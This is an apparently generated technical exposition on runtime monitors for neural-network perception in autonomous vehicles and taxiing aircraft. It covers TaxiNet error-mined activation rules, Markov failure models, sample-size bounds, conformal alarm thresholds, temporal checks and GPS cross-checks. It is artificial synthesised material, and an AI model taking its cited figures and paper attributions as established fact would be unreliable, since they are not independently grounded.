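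Păsăreanu and colleagues built a monitor for TaxiNet from known errors and then calculated how much safer it would make the aircraft. They ran the network on 5,554 labelled images and marked those on which its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for rules that only the marked images satisfied. Each rule sets limits on the activations of some of the 160 neurons in the last three layers before the output. One rule, which limits seven neurons, matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The team kept the rules that matched many images, and the monitor rejects any new image that satisfies at least one of them.

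Of 11,108 other images used to test the rules, 9,125 passed. The test divided headings into three ranges (left, straight and right) and positions into five. The estimated heading was in the correct range for 70% of all images and 76% of accepted ones. The paper's confusion matrices show that the network made 3,333 heading errors, of which 2,190 passed. The monitor caught the other 34%, about twice as many as rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught. About three quarters of the position errors passed.

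The results for position vary with where the aircraft was:

| True position | Estimate in the correct range, all images | Estimate in the correct range, accepted images | Estimate on the centre line, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 25.4% | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| Near left | 36.8% | 43.9% | 55.6% |
| Centre | 84.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Near right | 65.8% | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Far right | 35.6% | 42.2% | 23.2% |

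When the aircraft was far to the left, an accepted estimate was slightly more likely to place it on the centre line than in the correct range. The monitor helped least in the near-right range, where it caught about 5% of the position errors and accepted estimates were slightly less accurate than estimates overall. In the two far ranges, where errors matter most, it caught about a quarter of the errors, compared with 69% on the centre line.

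Accepted readings were off by 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees on average, compared with 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees for all readings. Both accepted averages exceed the limits of 1 metre and 5 degrees that the team used to define an error when mining the rules, so acceptance does not keep the error within those limits. The rules also detect only errors that resemble earlier ones, so a strange image that matches no rule is accepted.

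### From error counts to the chance of leaving the taxiway

A confusion matrix shows how often each true value leads to each estimate. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with probabilities like these in a model of the closed loop.

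At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random from the probabilities for the true state. It then applies the steering rule and moves the aircraft to its next state. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The version with the monitor uses the probabilities for accepted images. Each image passes with a probability of 0.821. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

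The team found that the monitor made failures less likely. They plotted the probabilities without listing them, but the values can be recalculated from the published model. For an aircraft that starts on the line, points straight ahead and receives five steering commands, the monitor lowers the probability of turning more than 35 degrees from 4.1% to 1.8%, and the probability of leaving the taxiway from 3.3% to 1.7%.

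In this model, a monitor can halve the failures while accepting two thirds of the heading errors because each failure takes several wrong commands. Turning too far takes at least two, and leaving the taxiway takes at least three. The monitor reduces the probability that the first command is wrong only from 39% to 32%, but the model draws each estimate independently of the previous one, so the reductions multiply over successive commands. If a single cause spoiled several pictures in a row, the reductions would not multiply in this way, and the benefit would probably be much smaller.

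The same independence assumption also makes aborts look too rare. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the monitor rejects one picture of a scene, it will probably reject the next one too, so a real aircraft would abort far more often.

Besides independence, the model assumes that the input distribution stays fixed. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for the limited number of images but not for a change in conditions. The intervals took so much computing that the team could obtain them only for runs of a few steps.

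*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. The study then built a separate Markov model for each lighting condition, without the mined rules, and joined the models into runs of 40 steps. The table gives the highest probability of straying too far from the centre line for two kinds of start.

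| Lighting | At least 90% likely to start on the line and straight | At least 90% likely to start far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

For a start on the line, the single model's result is ten times too high in bright light and little more than half the true figure in the dark. ("True" here means according to the separate models, which still treat successive images in the same light as independent.)

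The study also gives a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that each 20-step stretch, bright or dark, has a failure probability of at most ε from any permitted distribution of starting states, and that the aircraft's distribution at the end is again a permitted one. (In this formula, ε is a probability and not an error in metres.) Then *k* stretches in any order have a failure probability of at most

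1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>

With ε = 1% and ten stretches, this is 9.6%. The bound covers only the conditions for which engineers have collected images.

### How many accepted readings a test needs

Engineers can also estimate the error rate among accepted readings directly. They fix the network, the monitor and the error bound, then collect new labelled images. They discard the images that the monitor rejects and count how many of the remaining readings have an error above the bound.

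Suppose that they find none. If the true error rate among accepted readings were *p*, the probability of seeing no error in *n* independent readings would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Establishing a limit of 1% takes 299 error-free readings, 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. For a limit *p*, a single error raises the number of readings needed from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*, and two errors raise it to 6.3/*p*. If engineers adjust the monitor after finding an error, they need new images to test it, because the old ones have influenced the design.

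A large test can also confirm that a monitor is inadequate. Of the 9,125 TaxiNet images that the monitor accepted, 2,190 (24%) had heading errors. If the images are independent, the true error rate is below 25% with 95% confidence. Testing more images would make this estimate more precise, but it would not make the readings more accurate.

Pictures from the same run are not independent. Suppose engineers have 3,000 error-free pictures from 30 taxiing runs. If the pictures were independent, they would support a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, but if errors always affected a whole run, the test would have only 30 independent samples and would support a limit of 9.5%. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) avoids the problem by stating the rule for independent episodes instead of single readings. If all *N* episodes meet a requirement, the probability that a new one violates it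 is at most 1 − β<sup>1/*N*</sup>, with confidence 1 − β. For 300 taxiing runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 1% per run, however many pictures each run contains.

Engineers can also get a limit in metres by taking the largest accepted error in each run, up to the first alarm, and applying the whole-run conformal calibration that Geng and colleagues describe. If the 95% bound is at most ε, the accepted errors in a new run stay within ε with at least 95% probability. But if the monitor accepted a four-metre error in ten of 99 calibration runs, the bound would be at least four metres. This method tests the network and the monitor together, and it would count an error on a familiar image like any other.

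A limit of this kind applies to new runs from the same conditions as the test. Without a monitor, TaxiNet's heading error rate is about 9% in bright light and 46% in the dark, so a test with the wrong mixture of lighting could be very misleading. Engineers can avoid this for known conditions by testing each one separately, but each then needs its own 3/*p* samples. For an unknown condition, they can only add a term to the limit for how different the condition might be. If no event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, a failure limit of 5% becomes 15%.

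### Using a measured miss rate

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a result by Kaczmarek that bounds the risk of failure over a limited period in terms of a monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay.

A simplified bound shows how misses and delays contribute. Let *h* be the probability that a dangerous error begins at a given picture, *m* the miss rate for such errors and *d* the probability that an alarm comes too late. If the fallback always works after a timely alarm, the probability of failure within *T* pictures is at most

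*T* *h* [*m* + (1 − *m*) *d*]

Ten pictures a second is 36,000 an hour. Suppose *h* is one in a million and *d* is 10%. The bound is then 3.0% for a miss rate of 80%, which is roughly that of the activation monitor in the runway study. It falls to 0.5% if the miss rate is 5%, and late alarms then contribute more than misses. The bound adds the probabilities for all pictures, so it holds even if errors are correlated in time.

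A proof that relies on a monitor's measured miss rate, the share of errors it accepts, holds only if that rate applies to the errors that occur in use. Al-Eryani argues that deliberate attacks have no such rate, because an attacker can choose inputs that the monitor cannot distinguish from safe ones. Retraining the network can also change the miss rate, because it may remove the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose that a network makes 100 errors in a test and the monitor accepts 20 of them. After retraining, the network makes only 50 errors on the same images, but the monitor still accepts 20. The miss rate has risen from 20% to 40%, and the old rate would predict only 10 accepted errors.

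Engineers can measure the network's error rate and the monitor's miss rate separately and multiply them, but this saves testing only if they can produce errors faster than errors occur naturally. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* describes this approach for monitors in general, using extensive simulation to estimate the monitor's success rate. To show that a monitor misses fewer than one error in 1,000, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 independent errors, and it must catch them all. If the network makes one error in 1,000 images, finding 3,000 natural errors takes three million images, as many as a direct test of the combined rate. Simulated rain or artificial noise can supply errors much faster, but a monitor that catches these errors may still miss one caused by a side marking on a clear morning.

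Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so as to limit the miss rate, using runs in which the perception error exceeds its bound. In its simplest form, calibration of this kind works as follows:

1. For each of these runs, record the highest anomaly score up to the moment when the error first exceeds the bound.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With 99 runs, use the fifth lowest as the alarm threshold.
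3. In operation, raise an alarm when the score reaches this threshold.

If a new failing run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it triggers no alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is a poor indicator of error, but a poor score causes more false alarms. For example, if a tenth of the failing runs had scores typical of normal driving, the threshold would have to be so low that normal driving also triggered alarms.

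This method comes closer to what the safety argument requires than the others based on a familiarity score. It limits how often an error larger than a set bound goes undetected, and the controller is designed to tolerate errors within that bound. The controller also keeps a fallback plan at every step that does not use the perception network. However, engineers must collect runs in which the network fails, including enough of the failures that look familiar.

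### Checking outputs over time

A monitor can also check whether a sequence of outputs is plausible. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested this on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their monitor, FAME, required that, while a pedestrian was within 30 metres in front of the car, the detector report the pedestrian with a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They wrote this rule in a formal language for signals that change over time and generated the monitor's code from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

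In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed to meet the requirement 31 times. FAME flagged 29 of these failures. In one case, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the disappearance of someone it had been tracking nearby. In another, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The detector never lost the second pedestrian completely, so this was more a drop in confidence than a perception error. The 29 flagged failures are therefore not all errors of the kind a safety proof requires.

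In both misses, the detector reported a pedestrian as another kind of object, such as a statue, with a high score. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a new rule, that the detector must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires the ground truth. Engineers have it in a simulator, where they know which objects are pedestrians, but a monitor in a car would need another source for that information.

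The miss rate is also uncertain because there were so few failures. Two misses in 31 failures is a rate of 6.5%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 21%. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs.

FAME accepts a sequence only if the scores have been high and steady. This can rule out flickering detections, but a detector that is consistently wrong may satisfy the same kind of rule. The monitor also has nothing to track if the detector never reports a pedestrian.

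### Checking that the next command is safe

Some monitors guarantee safety without limiting the perception error. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived one that uses only the estimates, so it can run without the true state. They also derived a version that uses both the estimates and the true state, which permits more sequences but needs another source for the true state.

Their simplest model, with three positions and three headings, shows how the estimates-only version works. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Suppose a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. The monitor accepts this estimate because the aircraft can still recover from one wrong turn. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. Another right turn would exceed the heading limit, and going straight would take it off the taxiway, so the monitor accepts the next estimate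 only if it leads to a left turn.

The monitor can do this because the starting state is known and every command has a fixed effect. It has seven internal states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, so it in effect tracks the aircraft from its commands. On a real taxiway, the starting position is uncertain, and wind or tyre slip can change the effect of a command. A monitor that allowed for this would have to track more possible positions and would reject more estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no sequence of estimates is safe in every possible case, and the monitor would then accept nothing.

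The method scales fairly well. With 101 ranges of position and three of heading, the algorithm took about 82 seconds to produce a monitor with 301 states. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In long runs, the probability of an alarm approached 1 for both networks, although it rose more slowly for the more accurate one.

An accepted estimate can be far from the true value, but the resulting command is safe if the model of the aircraft is right. This guarantee is stronger than any that an activation monitor provides, and it also holds for familiar images. The fallback still has to work from every state in which an alarm can occur, including when the aircraft is pointing towards the edge.

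### Correcting the estimate

A system can act on the most dangerous state that is consistent with an estimate, instead of accepting or rejecting the estimate. Miao and colleagues did this for the simulated cruise control described earlier, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to learn the sets of possible states. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away and the set of possible distances runs from 12 to 25 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 12 metres.

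The team proved that this keeps the car safe if two conditions hold. The set must contain the true state at every step, and any command that is safe in the riskiest state must also be safe in the others. The second condition is reasonable for following distance, since braking hard enough for a distance of 12 metres is also safe at 25 metres. It is harder to meet for lane position, because steering left is safe near the right edge but dangerous near the left edge. If the set includes both edges, no single state can represent all the others.

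In tests, the set contained the true state for 91.2% of samples. All 54 combinations of weather, road and steering method were safe when the controller received the true state, but 45 were unsafe when it relied on perception without the correction. The correction succeeded in 6 of 15 cases with one steering method, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third, so the effect of the errors depended heavily on the controller.

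The proof is sound, but its first condition is as hard to establish as the error bound, and that condition did not hold in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. If the network sometimes reports a clear road when another car is 12 metres ahead, the set for "clear road" has to include that distance. The controlled car would then have to slow down whenever the network reported a clear road, unless another source of information could rule out the danger.

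### Comparing the network with another sensor

An independent measurement can bound the perception error directly. Let *x* be the aircraft's true position, *x̂* the network's estimate and *y* a measurement from GPS. Suppose that GPS is never off by more than *s*, and that the monitor accepts the estimate only if it differs from *y* by at most *d*. For every accepted estimate,

|*x̂* − *x*| ≤ |*x̂* − *y*| + |*y* − *x*| ≤ *d* + *s*

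If *s* and *d* are both 2 metres, an accepted estimate is never off by more than 4 metres. The centre-line aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line for any error bound up to 8 metres, so even this rough check would be enough to complete the aircraft's safety argument. The proof does not use the network's activations and holds regardless of how familiar an image looks.

A smaller *d* gives a tighter error bound but again can cause more false alarms. If *d* is smaller than *s*, GPS error alone can make the monitor reject a perfect estimate. Avoiding this requires *d* to be at least *s*, so the error bound cannot be less than 2*s*. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes a similar compromise for a second perception channel that searches for objects the first one missed. Making this channel more sensitive reduces misses but causes more unnecessary braking, so the paper proposes a series of filters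 to reduce these false alarms.

GPS error can also exceed its stated limit, *s*. An accepted estimate can be off by more than *d* + *s* only when this happens, so if GPS exceeds *s* on 0.1% of readings, at most 0.1% of readings can produce such an estimate, however bad the network is. If the network has errors larger than *d* + *s* on 1% of readings, and these are independent of the GPS errors, the maximum falls to 0.001%. But if both fail for the same reason, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

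Common causes of error in different sensors are easy to overlook. A terminal building can disturb GPS reception and cast a shadow across the centre line at the same place. GPS also needs a map to convert a location into a distance from the line, so an error in the map shifts every measurement. An inertial sensor measures changes in motion, so it needs a starting position from another source. If the camera supplies it, the inertial estimate starts with the camera's error and the two sources agree. In Cofer's taxiing system, one of the three extra position estimates came from conventional image processing. If that estimate used the same camera as the network, glare or a dirty lens could have affected both.

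A disagreement between two sources does not show which one is wrong. With three sources, a majority vote can identify a single fault, but two sources with a shared fault can outvote the correct one. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents the available checks as a graph, uses it to identify faulty components, and studies the limits of what such checks can reveal.

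Showing by testing alone that sensors fail independently takes many trials. To support a joint failure rate below one in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a joint failure. They can reduce the risk of joint failure by using different physical principles, separate power supplies and separately checked maps, and by testing specifically in places where one cause might affect several sensors.
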